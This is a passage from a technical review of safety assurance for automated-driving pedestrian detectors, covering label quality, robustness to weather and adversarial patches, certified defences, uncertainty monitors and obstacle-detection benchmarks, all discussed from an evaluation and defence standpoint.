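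| Sampling audit | Nobody knows how many people are unlabelled | The auditors overlook people too |
| Soft labels | One person's opinion decided an ambiguous case | Nobody drew a box, or its position is uncertain |
| Ignore regions | The score penalises detections where annotators did not label everyone | Relevant people stand inside the regions |

Double annotation can reveal labelling errors more easily than it can show that labels are correct. If two annotators disagree on 4% of objects that have a clear answer, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a general upper limit on annotators' accuracy from their agreement. Annotators who agree perfectly can still make the same mistakes.

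In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), two experts annotated about 10% of an American test set twice, and the results differed by a single box. But the comparison treated boxes as equal at an IoU of 0.5 or more, which hides smaller differences in position. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) criticises such fixed thresholds for discarding information about how serious a disagreement is.

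**Soft labels** record the distribution of annotators' votes instead of a single class. If seven of eleven annotators see a pedestrian, the label is 0.64. Testers can then calculate the miss rate with and without the doubtful cases. For a safety claim, they should include even fairly doubtful cases, because the car should probably slow down for a shape that half the annotators consider a person.

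Annotators' votes are not always a reliable guide to the correct label. Annotators tend to accept a class that the software suggests. This raised the suggested class's share of votes by about six percentage points in a Cityscapes sample, but not in KITTI. In a 2025 study, the cheapest strategy, which asked eleven people a single question, introduced more errors than it corrected.

Ignore regions narrow the claim, so they belong in the context of G2. KITTI's ignore regions contain 41 overlooked pedestrians who are at least 40 pixels tall and whom the annotators recognised with a probability of at least 0.8. Before excluding such regions, developers need to show that nobody inside them is within the 30 metres that G2 covers.

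A sampling audit is the most direct way to measure the share of pedestrians without a label. Suppose developers divide G2's limit of 0.1% equally between labelled pedestrians whom the detector misses and unlabelled pedestrians. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% are unlabelled, auditors would have to check about 6,000 independent pedestrians and find every one labelled. At the nearly four minutes per box that the 2025 procedure required, this would take about 380 hours, which is feasible for a carmaker's test set.

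The auditors themselves must also overlook almost nobody, which is the harder condition to meet. The 0.5% that remained after the 2025 re-annotation is still ten times the permitted share. Auditors could do better by using lidar and neighbouring video frames, but they would need evidence that this works. Without that evidence, G2 is discharged only under the assumption that the labels are complete.

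## Robustness to weather, sensor noise and adversarial patches

Correct labels make a measured miss rate reliable only for conditions like those in the test images. The same detector may do worse in fog, with a dirty lens, or when somebody wears a pattern designed to hide them from it. Developers often cover all of these cases by claiming that the detector is "robust", but an assurance case needs two separate claims:

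- **Natural disturbance:** The detector keeps to its limits in the weather, light and sensor noise that occur within the ODD.
- **Deception:** The detector keeps to its limits when somebody deliberately tries to mislead it.

Rare failures matter more for claims about adversarial patches than for claims about natural disturbances. If one pattern in a billion makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the natural-disturbance claim is hardly affected, because the pattern will almost never occur by chance. But an attacker who finds the pattern can print it and use it repeatedly.

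Evidence that a perception model resists adversarial attacks is weak evidence that it resists natural-looking disturbances, and vice versa. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and 61 object detectors. Among the segmentation models, the two kinds of resistance were only loosely related, and the researchers concluded that each needs its own work.

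### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark measures how much a detector's score falls when software damages the test images in a controlled way. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted an existing benchmark for image classifiers. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression), each at five levels of severity. Testers run the detector on all 75 versions of the test set and average the scores:

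mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

P(c, s) is the score for corruption *c* at severity *s*, and mPC is the mean performance under corruption. The relative performance, rPC, is mPC divided by the score on clean images.

Michaelis and colleagues trained three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes. The first used the original images, and the second used copies in which software had replaced the textures with those of paintings. The third used both, so that the network would rely less on texture.

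| Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Painted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 52% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |

The detector trained on the original images lost two thirds of its score. The table also shows that rPC is a poor acceptance criterion, because a detector can raise its rPC by performing worse on clean images. The version trained only on painted images has the highest rPC, but the version trained on both original and painted images is better on clean and on corrupted images.

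An average over 15 corruptions can also hide a complete failure under one of them. A detector that keeps 80% of its score under 14 corruptions and detects nothing in fog still has an rPC of 75%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* addresses this by reporting the worst result over all corruptions. For a safety claim, developers need the miss rate for each condition in the ODD.

Developers cannot choose a corruption's severity by how much it changes the image. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but do relatively little harm, while a few noisy pixels can do a lot. In *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset with graded fog, two standard measures of image quality did not predict how well detectors performed.

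### Detectors in real bad weather

The 2019 study also included real photographs. A detector trained on clear-weather images from BDD100k kept 99% of its score on images tagged as rainy and 85% on snowy ones. One trained on daytime images kept 72% on nighttime images. The rain result is less reassuring than it looks because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images from BDD100k and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how well YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, detected people.

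| Condition | Labelled people | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 63.9% | 55.2% |
| Fog | 238 | 57.3% | 45.4% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 48.8% | 42.1% |
| Snow | 778 | 57.5% | 47.3% |
| Night | 829 | 41.8% | 36.2% |

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but the clear images come from one dataset and the others from another, so cities, cameras and annotators changed along with the weather. YOLO11m's average over all four classes was even slightly higher in fog (68.8%) than on clear days (68.2%), which fog can hardly explain. The fog images contain only 23 buses, so a few easy ones could have raised the average. A clear-weather test set from the same streets would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the change in dataset.

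The same problem with relative scores appears in this study. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80%, and Mahin and colleagues describe it as the most robust model. But it scored lower than YOLO11m at detecting people in all four bad conditions.

Newer designs have not removed the problem. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors on corrupted everyday photographs, and all four performed steadily worse as the corruption became more severe. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that robustness had improved more slowly than performance on clean images. These are research detectors, and Mahin and colleagues deliberately excluded bad weather from training, which a carmaker would not do. The results are therefore weak evidence about cars on sale, but they show that a good clear-weather score is not enough to support a claim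 about performance in fog or at night.

Real test data for such claims are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the well-known Foggy Driving collection has 101 images. Even if a detector found all 238 people in ACDC's fog images, and the detections were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 1.25%, more than twelve times the limit in goal G2.

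### Robust training as evidence

In KI Absicherung's scheme, corruption tests are part of evaluating insufficiencies, in this case brittleness. The researchers proposed using recordings of real disturbances as well as artificial noise, blur and colour shifts. Nagel lists a general GSN argument for a network's robustness to various disturbances, with examples of artificial fog and noise added to KITTI images.

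Robust training is a design-time control that changes how a network is trained so that disturbances do less harm. The project's chapter *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness* combines it with compression, which makes a network small enough for a car's computer. The method raised a segmentation network's mean performance under corruption (mPC) by 8.39 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 2.93 points on the project's synthetic images, with only minor losses on undisturbed images.

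A gain of 8.39 points is evidence that the measure works, but developers need a limit to judge the separate claim that the resulting network is good enough. The smaller gain on the synthetic images suggests that developers should measure the effect again on data from their own ODD.

According to Schwalbe, a method can be accepted as evidence only if it measures what the claim is about, is known to work, and is correctly applied. Robust training makes the last condition easy to violate. Michaelis and colleagues prohibited training on the 15 corruptions in their benchmark because it is meant to test how a detector handles disturbances it was not trained on. The compression method passes this check, since it also helped with alterations that the network had not seen in training.

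*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains lidar detectors on the same six types of corruption used in the test. Scores under corruption rose in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was a pedestrian detector whose average precision fell from 4.19 to 3.87, though it was already too inaccurate to be useful. Because the same software generates the corruptions for training and testing, the 11 gains support a claim about those six simulated corruptions, but not a general claim of robustness.

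Developers whose ODD includes fog should train on fog. In *FogDrive*, training on several fog densities worked better than training on one, and training directly on foggy images worked better than removing the fog with software before detection. But if the same program generates the fog in both the training and test images, the network may learn the program's peculiarities, so the test needs real fog, or at least fog from an independent source.

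### From artificial fog to real fog

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether results in artificial weather predict results in real weather. They scored segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on both artificially corrupted Cityscapes images, at the middle severity, and real images from ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

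| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The squared correlation shows that the artificial snow test accounts for about 75% of the variation between models in real snow, while the artificial fog test accounts for only 12% in real fog. Artificial frost, which overlays pictures of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

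Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. This may be reasonable for choosing between models, because a correlation shows whether their ranking carries over to real conditions, but a safety claim in an assurance case depends on the miss rate itself. Suppose three detectors find 90%, 80% and 70% of pedestrians in artificial fog, and 60%, 50% and 40% in real fog. The correlation is perfect, yet each detector misses an extra 30% of all pedestrians in real fog.

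*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real photographs. It states that this match does not establish that robustness results carry over to real weather.

More physical models of fog give developers a scale that they can relate to the ODD. Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, in which contrast falls with distance *d* as e^(−βd). Visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, is about 3/β, so the three published levels correspond to roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres. The detector trained on the original images kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its score at these levels. Hawkins's haze test lacked such a scale. With one, a developer can claim, for example, that the detector meets its limit down to a visibility of 300 metres, and then check a few points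 on the curve in real fog. Real fog is still needed because the formula leaves out drops on the lens, glowing headlights and patchy fog.

Developers should be careful about extrapolating performance beyond the conditions they have tested. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that combine cameras and lidar in simulated fog. Performance was stable at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres, which a test that ended at 150 metres would not have shown.

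### Disturbances that occur together

On a winter evening, darkness, rain, a dirty lens and motion blur may all degrade the camera's images at once, but the benchmark of Michaelis and colleagues applies only one corruption at a time.

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues tested six camera-lidar detectors under 16 types of corruption, six of which combine a camera fault with a separate lidar fault. Losing some camera images or part of the lidar's returns had little effect on its own, but performance fell substantially when both happened together. The combined loss was much larger than the sum of the separate losses, so a developer could not have estimated it by testing each fault separately and adding the results.

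The likely reason is that each sensor had been compensating for the other. KI Absicherung's argument relies on a fusion component to catch what the camera misses, so it is strong for faults that affect one sensor and weakest for conditions that impair several, such as heavy snow. *FogDrive* found that adding radar, which fog hardly affects, improved detection at every fog density. This result supports choosing sensors with different weaknesses, but it comes only from a simulator.

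Testing pairs of disturbances takes too little computing time to justify leaving them out. Fifteen corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five severities each there are 2,625 combinations. Applied to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, these produce about 1.3 million test images, which a detector running at 20 images a second can process in 18 hours. Making the pairs realistic is harder. For example, adding artificial rain to an artificially darkened image does not produce the reflections of headlights on a wet road. Developers could use artificial pairs to find the most damaging combinations, then collect real images of those. Until they do, a claim about combinations is discharged at most under the assumption that artificial pairs resemble real ones.

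### What an adversarial patch does to a person detector

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to mislead a neural network when the pattern appears in a camera image. It can be on a shirt, a sign or the back of a van, so the attacker does not need access to the automated car. People can usually see the patch clearly, but to them it looks like a strange print and does not hide the person wearing it.

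Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, digitally inserted an adversarial patch into photographs of people. The detector YOLOv2 then found only about 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so most of the effect came from the design of the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because printing changes the colours, the fabric creases and the viewing angle varies. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that their pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames in a digital test and 57% in a physical one. An earlier design achieved only 18% on a moving person. Digital results can therefore exaggerate the danger, but 57% is too high to ignore. Because YOLOv2 is an old detector, a developer would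 have to repeat such tests on its current detector.

### From hidden frames to a vehicle that fails to stop

A pattern that hides someone in 57% of frames does not necessarily stop the car from braking, because a tracker could bridge most gaps of less than 20 frames, or one second of video. The misses are not independent, since a patch may work at some distances and fail at others. If they were independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be about 1 in 76,000. But if the patch works throughout the range in which the car has to start braking, the tracker has no detections in that range to work from.

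Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* whether published attacks on stop-sign detection would make a complete driving system break traffic rules. None of the representative earlier attacks did. When the researchers designed attacks that took the whole vehicle into account, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because of their design, and a safety case cannot treat their failure as proof that the vehicle is protected.

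*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied commercial vehicles. Some academic attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but they did not transfer well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. One probable reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it.

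Such a memory can make it much harder to hide a sign from the car. In the stop-sign example, the car films the sign in about 115 frames on its approach. By a rough calculation, if a patch hides the sign in 95% of frames and the misses are independent, the car still has a 99.7% chance of recognising it at least once. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there, because a false recognition in a single frame may be enough. Developers therefore need separate limits for hidden and for invented objects.

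Adding radar or lidar to a camera system makes an attack harder, since a printed pattern has little effect on either. But Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that an object's shape can mislead cameras and lidar together. In simulation, their attack caused a collision in every run with an industry-grade driving system. An assurance case can therefore cite sensor fusion to lower the estimated risk from printed patches, but the presence of lidar is not enough to support a claim that the perception system resists deception.

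### What certified defences guarantee

Testing against known attacks cannot show that a new one will fail. For a given image, a certified defence mathematically guarantees that the result stays correct whatever pattern an attacker puts in the patch, provided the patch is no larger than a stated size.

Many of these defences make several copies of the image and mask a different area in each. If the masks are large enough, at least one covers the whole patch, so the attacker cannot influence that copy. If the network still gives the right answer on the copies needed for the proof, the defence can guarantee that no patch of that size would have changed the result.

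Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) reported that *PatchCleanser*, their defence for image classifiers, correctly classified 83.9% of test images without an attack. For 62.1% of test images, it could guarantee the correct class against any square patch covering 2% of the image. The remaining images are not necessarily vulnerable, but the defence cannot guarantee the correct class for them. In *ObjectSeeker* (2023), Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues extended PatchCleanser's masking approach to object detectors and patches that hide objects, and performance on clean images fell by only about one percentage point.

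Defending against adversarial patches by masking requires the detector to process many masked copies of each frame, which is difficult within the time available in a car. The guarantee that a patch will not hide an object also covers only some objects. It is hardest to give for a patch on a pedestrian's own body, because the mask that removes the patch also removes part of the person. The guarantee does not cover false detections of pedestrians, which could cause ghost braking.

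A patch grows in the image as the car approaches, so a limit on its share of the image corresponds to a different physical size at each distance. Suppose a guarantee covers square patches of up to 1% of the image, which is 96 by 96 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 pixel image. With the camera from the pedestrian contract, a print 40 cm wide stays within this limit until the car is about five metres away. A poster two metres wide on the back of a van exceeds it at 25 metres. Developers should therefore state the limit as a patch size in metres at a given distance, and check whether it holds at every distance where the car still has to decide to brake.

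### Who owns the claim about deception

The distinction between natural and adversarial robustness is well established. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treats natural disturbances as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards. KI Absicherung's survey of methods, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), similarly suggests that adversarial robustness may be more of a security issue, while robustness to corruption is highly relevant to safety. SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, so the claim that the perception system resists deception belongs in the security case, which for road vehicles follows ISO/SAE 21434.

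Automotive security teams mostly protect computers, networks and software updates. These protections do not stop an adversarial patch printed on a shirt, because the camera is working and the image is genuine. The perception team can test and improve the detector but may regard attacks as outside its task, so each team can reasonably assume that the other is responsible for adversarial patches.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, one sub-goal for a railway track detector is an argument that robustness against adversarial attacks is not relevant to the use case. Experts in safety, AI and the railway domain have to approve the argument. Including it is better than leaving the subject out, because a reviewer can challenge it. The argument would be much harder to make for a car on a public street, where anyone can put a sticker on a sign or a vehicle.

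Another option is to combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, so that both start from the same description of the system. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) do this in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. One threat they assess is a sticker that makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rate its impact as high, its feasibility as medium and the resulting risk as high. These ratings are expert judgements made without measuring how well such a sticker works, so vehicle-level tests would be needed to support them.

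Some cases are hard to classify as either attacks or functional insufficiencies. The print on an ordinary shirt may happen to confuse the detector. Because nobody intended an attack, this is a functional insufficiency and belongs in the safety case. Someone may also wear an anti-surveillance pattern to avoid shop cameras, without thinking of cars. The pattern has the same effect on the detector as an attack and puts the wearer in the same danger.

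It would probably work best to put the claim that the risk from deliberate deception is acceptable in the security case, with a named person responsible for it. The perception team would supply the test results, and the safety case would refer to the claim explicitly instead of assuming that nobody will try to deceive the car. If the security case lacks this claim, the safety case rests on an unsupported assumption, and Goal G2 applies only where nobody has designed a pedestrian's clothes or surroundings to mislead the detector.

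## Uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Robust training reduces a detector's errors but does not eliminate them. Developers can therefore add a run-time monitor, which checks the detector while the car is driving and raises an alarm when its output is probably wrong. The safety argument then accepts that the network will sometimes miss a pedestrian, but claims that the vehicle will usually recognise the error and respond safely. This requires four sub-claims:

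- **Detection:** The monitor flags most dangerous errors.
- **False alarms:** It rarely flags frames in which the detector is right.
- **Timing:** The alarm comes early enough for the car to respond.
- **Reaction:** The car has a safe response to the alarm.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht compare a monitor based on uncertainty estimates with the diagnostics used for random hardware faults under ISO 26262. Engineers list the possible faults, design a way to detect each one and measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults detected. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this the most promising way to assess uncertainty estimates too. Testers can set an uncertainty threshold and count how many missed pedestrians the monitor flags, even though they can't look up the true uncertainty of an image.

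### Confidence scores, dropout and ensembles

The simplest monitor uses the network's own confidence score. For each candidate object, the network computes a number a_c for every class *c*. The softmax function converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

v_c = exp(a_c / T) / Σ_k exp(a_k / T)

A detector's scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. The scores tend to be too high, partly because training labels give all the probability to one class. Developers can improve the calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before the softmax converts them to scores. T is normally 1, and developers choose a better value using separate data. If the raw outputs are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background", the pedestrian's score is 0.95 with T = 1 and 0.82 with T = 2.

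With only two classes, however, changing the temperature T changes the scores but not their order, so a monitor that flags the least certain 1% of outputs would still flag the same ones. Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but in this case it does not separate errors from correct outputs any better.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its connections each time. If the results differ widely, the output is uncertain. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting weights. The monitor measures how much their outputs differ.

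*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schon, 2020) found that ensembles gave consistently more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar result for image classifiers. Five networks were enough for a good ensemble, while dropout needed 10 to 20 runs. In the larger of the two networks tested, dropout produced almost no variation between runs. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues) gives a simple two-dimensional example in which dropout fails to indicate high uncertainty.

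Both methods make the timing claim harder to meet. If one run takes 50 milliseconds and the computer performs the runs one after another, 20 runs take a second. An ensemble of five takes a quarter of a second but needs memory for five networks.

### Meta-classification of detections

A monitor can also assess each of the detector's boxes separately. A group at the University of Wuppertal does this with meta-classification, which researchers also use to search for label errors. The group trains a second model on the detector's results on labelled images, using measurements such as each box's confidence score and size.

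*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds measurements based on the network's weights. The method treats the detector's own output as the correct label and calculates how strongly training on it would change the weights. A large change indicates uncertainty. These measurements were about as informative as those based on the output, and a meta-classifier performed better with both than with either alone. Meta-classification is well suited to filtering out false positives, but it cannot assess a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box.

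### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE's uncertainty wrappers estimate the probability of an error from the conditions the network is working in. A decision tree divides the inputs by factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. Developers then count the errors in each branch on separate data and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate. On the road, the wrapper finds the branch that matches the current conditions and returns that branch's limit. A second part of the wrapper checks whether the car is still within its intended area, for example by GPS. Experts can read the tree, which is an advantage in a safety case.

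*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the uncertainty wrapper that also uses results from earlier frames. The network classified German traffic signs in photographs with artificial rain, dirt and other disturbances. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper gave an error probability of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

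This limit is probably too optimistic for new signs. Groß and colleagues built the calibration data from 392 image series, using each in 28 artificial versions. If all versions of a sign succeeded or failed together, even 392 signs without an error could not support a limit below 1.7% at that confidence. The real amount of evidence lies between that case and one where all versions are independent.

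*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a related method for automated parking. The method derives the relevant conditions, such as fog and lighting, from the hazard analysis and combines them with the network's uncertainty in a probabilistic model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an error score into a statistical guarantee. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), it works with any trained model and produces sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers could use it to add a safety margin to a detector's boxes:

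1. They take *n* labelled pedestrians that they did not use for training.
2. For each one, they measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the labelled box.
3. They sort these scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the accepted error rate.
4. On the road, the software enlarges every box by that number of pixels.

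Let C(X) be the set of all boxes that fit inside the enlarged box for image X. For a new pedestrian with the true box Y, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 pedestrians and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 12 pixels, the software enlarges every box by 12 pixels.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. The new pedestrian's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that coverage may fail when the data change. Calibration in summer does not guarantee coverage for people in winter coats, and a few hundred frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another.

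Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over calibrations. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that it does not apply to a particular calibrated predictor, and they propose a guarantee that does. With 99 independent pedestrians, actual coverage varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a developer who expects 90% could easily get 87%. The guarantee also averages over people, and because children are a small share of pedestrians, the boxes could reach 99% coverage overall while failing for a third of children.

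Conformal prediction can support a claim about the position of detected pedestrians much better than a claim that the detector finds pedestrians. A missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge, so its nonconformity score is infinite. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians, no margin can provide 99% coverage.

### Remaining accuracy and remaining error

Henne and colleagues compare monitors by dividing a network's outputs into certain and uncertain ones at a chosen threshold. The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share of all inputs for which the output is certain and correct. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share for which it is certain but wrong, which is the dangerous case. When the output is uncertain, the system switches to a fallback mode.

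A stricter threshold lowers both rates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, Henne and colleagues could reduce the RER from almost 12% to 2% only by accepting an RAR of 75%. The system would then have been in fallback mode for the other 23% of images. The trade-off was much better for traffic signs, which are easier to classify.

In these terms, KI Absicherung's example criterion was an RAR of 95%, which does not limit dangerous errors tightly enough. Suppose two detectors have an RAR of 95%, but the first is uncertain about the other 5% of inputs, while the second is certain and wrong on all of them. Both meet the criterion, but the monitor catches none of the second detector's errors. A safety case therefore needs a separate limit on the RER.

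### Misses and false alarms in an hour of driving

A monitor that catches 90% of misses and flags only 1% of good frames seems accurate. But at 10 frames a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. The table assumes that every frame contains one relevant pedestrian and compares two detectors:

| Per hour | Detector misses 1% | Detector misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a miss | 360 | 36 |
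| Misses the monitor catches | 324 | 32.4 |
| Misses that remain | 36 | 3.6 |
| Good frames flagged | 356 | 360 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48% | 8% |

The monitor reduces misses by a factor of ten in both cases, but it also raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. With the better detector, more than nine out of ten alarms are false. Developers can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter alarm threshold, but the monitor then catches fewer misses.

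How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the car reacts to them. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three reactions: the car can stop, switch to a backup system, or continue more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. A car that stopped every ten seconds would be unusable and could cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down a little is a safer response to a doubtful alarm, but may not save a pedestrian already in front of the car.

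Combining several frames helps considerably if the errors are independent. Suppose the car reacts only when the monitor flags at least three of five consecutive frames. The chance of this in five good frames is about 1 in 100,000, which leaves roughly one false alarm every three hours. If the detector misses a pedestrian in all five frames, the monitor has a 99.1% chance of raising the alarm. Waiting for several frames delays the reaction by up to half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels up to seven metres.

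In practice, the same puddle or poster may trigger the monitor in frame after frame, and the monitor may repeatedly fail to flag the same missed pedestrian. If the monitor catches each miss either in every frame or in none, combining frames leaves the catch rate at 90%. If the 360 false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, there are still 18 runs an hour.

The traffic-sign test by Groß and colleagues shows how strong this dependence can be. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. At that rate, a majority vote over ten independent images would be wrong in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The actual vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases at the tenth image, even though the signs became larger as the car approached. They also found that multiplying the error probabilities of successive frames made the estimates highly overconfident. Developers should therefore measure the monitor's performance on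 whole encounters with pedestrians instead of calculating it from single frames.

### A pedestrian monitor in simulation

Yang and Wang used a driving simulator to test a monitor that checks the output of YOLOv4, an older detector, over time. The rule required any pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, the low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 frames. The monitor caught this because it had been tracking that person.

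These results are good, but the samples are small. With 95% confidence, the true catch rate could be as low as 79%, and up to 3.6% of ordinary runs could trigger a false alarm. If each run lasted a minute, that would be up to about two false alarms an hour.

In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang regard this as a gap in the specification and suggest adding a rule that a pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. But their version of the rule refers to the object's true class, which is not available to the monitor on the road. A monitor that relies on earlier detections also has nothing to compare if the detector never finds the pedestrian.

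### Road-obstacle benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors check whether an input is unlike the training data. Some reconstruct the image, as the autoencoders in SMIRK and KI Absicherung did. Others measure how far the network's internal features for the input are from those for the training images. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), most methods were designed for image classification and very few for object detection.

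On driving data, researchers mainly test whether such methods find unexpected objects on the road, such as lost cargo or animals. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares methods on several public benchmarks. In the table, the first percentage is the average precision for obstacle pixels, and the second is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

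| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (100 images) | SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle (30 images) | RoadAnomaly (60 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.0 / 45.6 | 43.4 / 3.8 | 20.6 / 68.4 |
| SML (standardised scores) | 36.6 / 14.5 | 18.6 / 91.3 | 25.8 / 49.7 |
| Yan and Elger | 75.0 / 11.2 | 93.2 / 0.4 | 75.6 / 28.9 |
| RPL+CoroCL | 70.6 / 2.5 | 96.9 / 0.1 | 71.6 / 17.7 |

The newer methods are much better than simple confidence scores. RPL+CoroCL trains on street scenes with pasted-in objects, while Yan and Elger's method needs no extra training. Yan and Elger's method has the highest average precision on Lost and Found, but when both methods are set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags more than four times as many normal pixels as RPL+CoroCL. For a safety claim, this false-positive rate is more important than average precision because the monitor has to catch nearly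 every obstacle.

Even a very low rate of wrongly flagged pixels does not show how often the car would react wrongly. On the Obstacle benchmark, RPL+CoroCL flags 0.09% of normal pixels, or up to about 1,900 per image. This could be one false obstacle of 43 by 43 pixels in every image, or a larger one in a few images. Developers need to know the number of false obstacles per hour, and measuring it requires long recordings of ordinary driving. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) is a step toward this. It compares 11 methods on four video benchmarks and uses information from several frames to make the results more accurate and consistent.

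Finding unfamiliar obstacles is also a different task from finding missed pedestrians. Yan and Elger's method looks for gaps in the area that the network labels as road. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then checks whether the object in each gap belongs to a known class. If CLIP classifies the object as a person with high confidence, the method gives the gap a low anomaly score, because people are a known class. This is correct for the benchmark, but a pedestrian monitor should raise an alarm if the detector has not reported that person.

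### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

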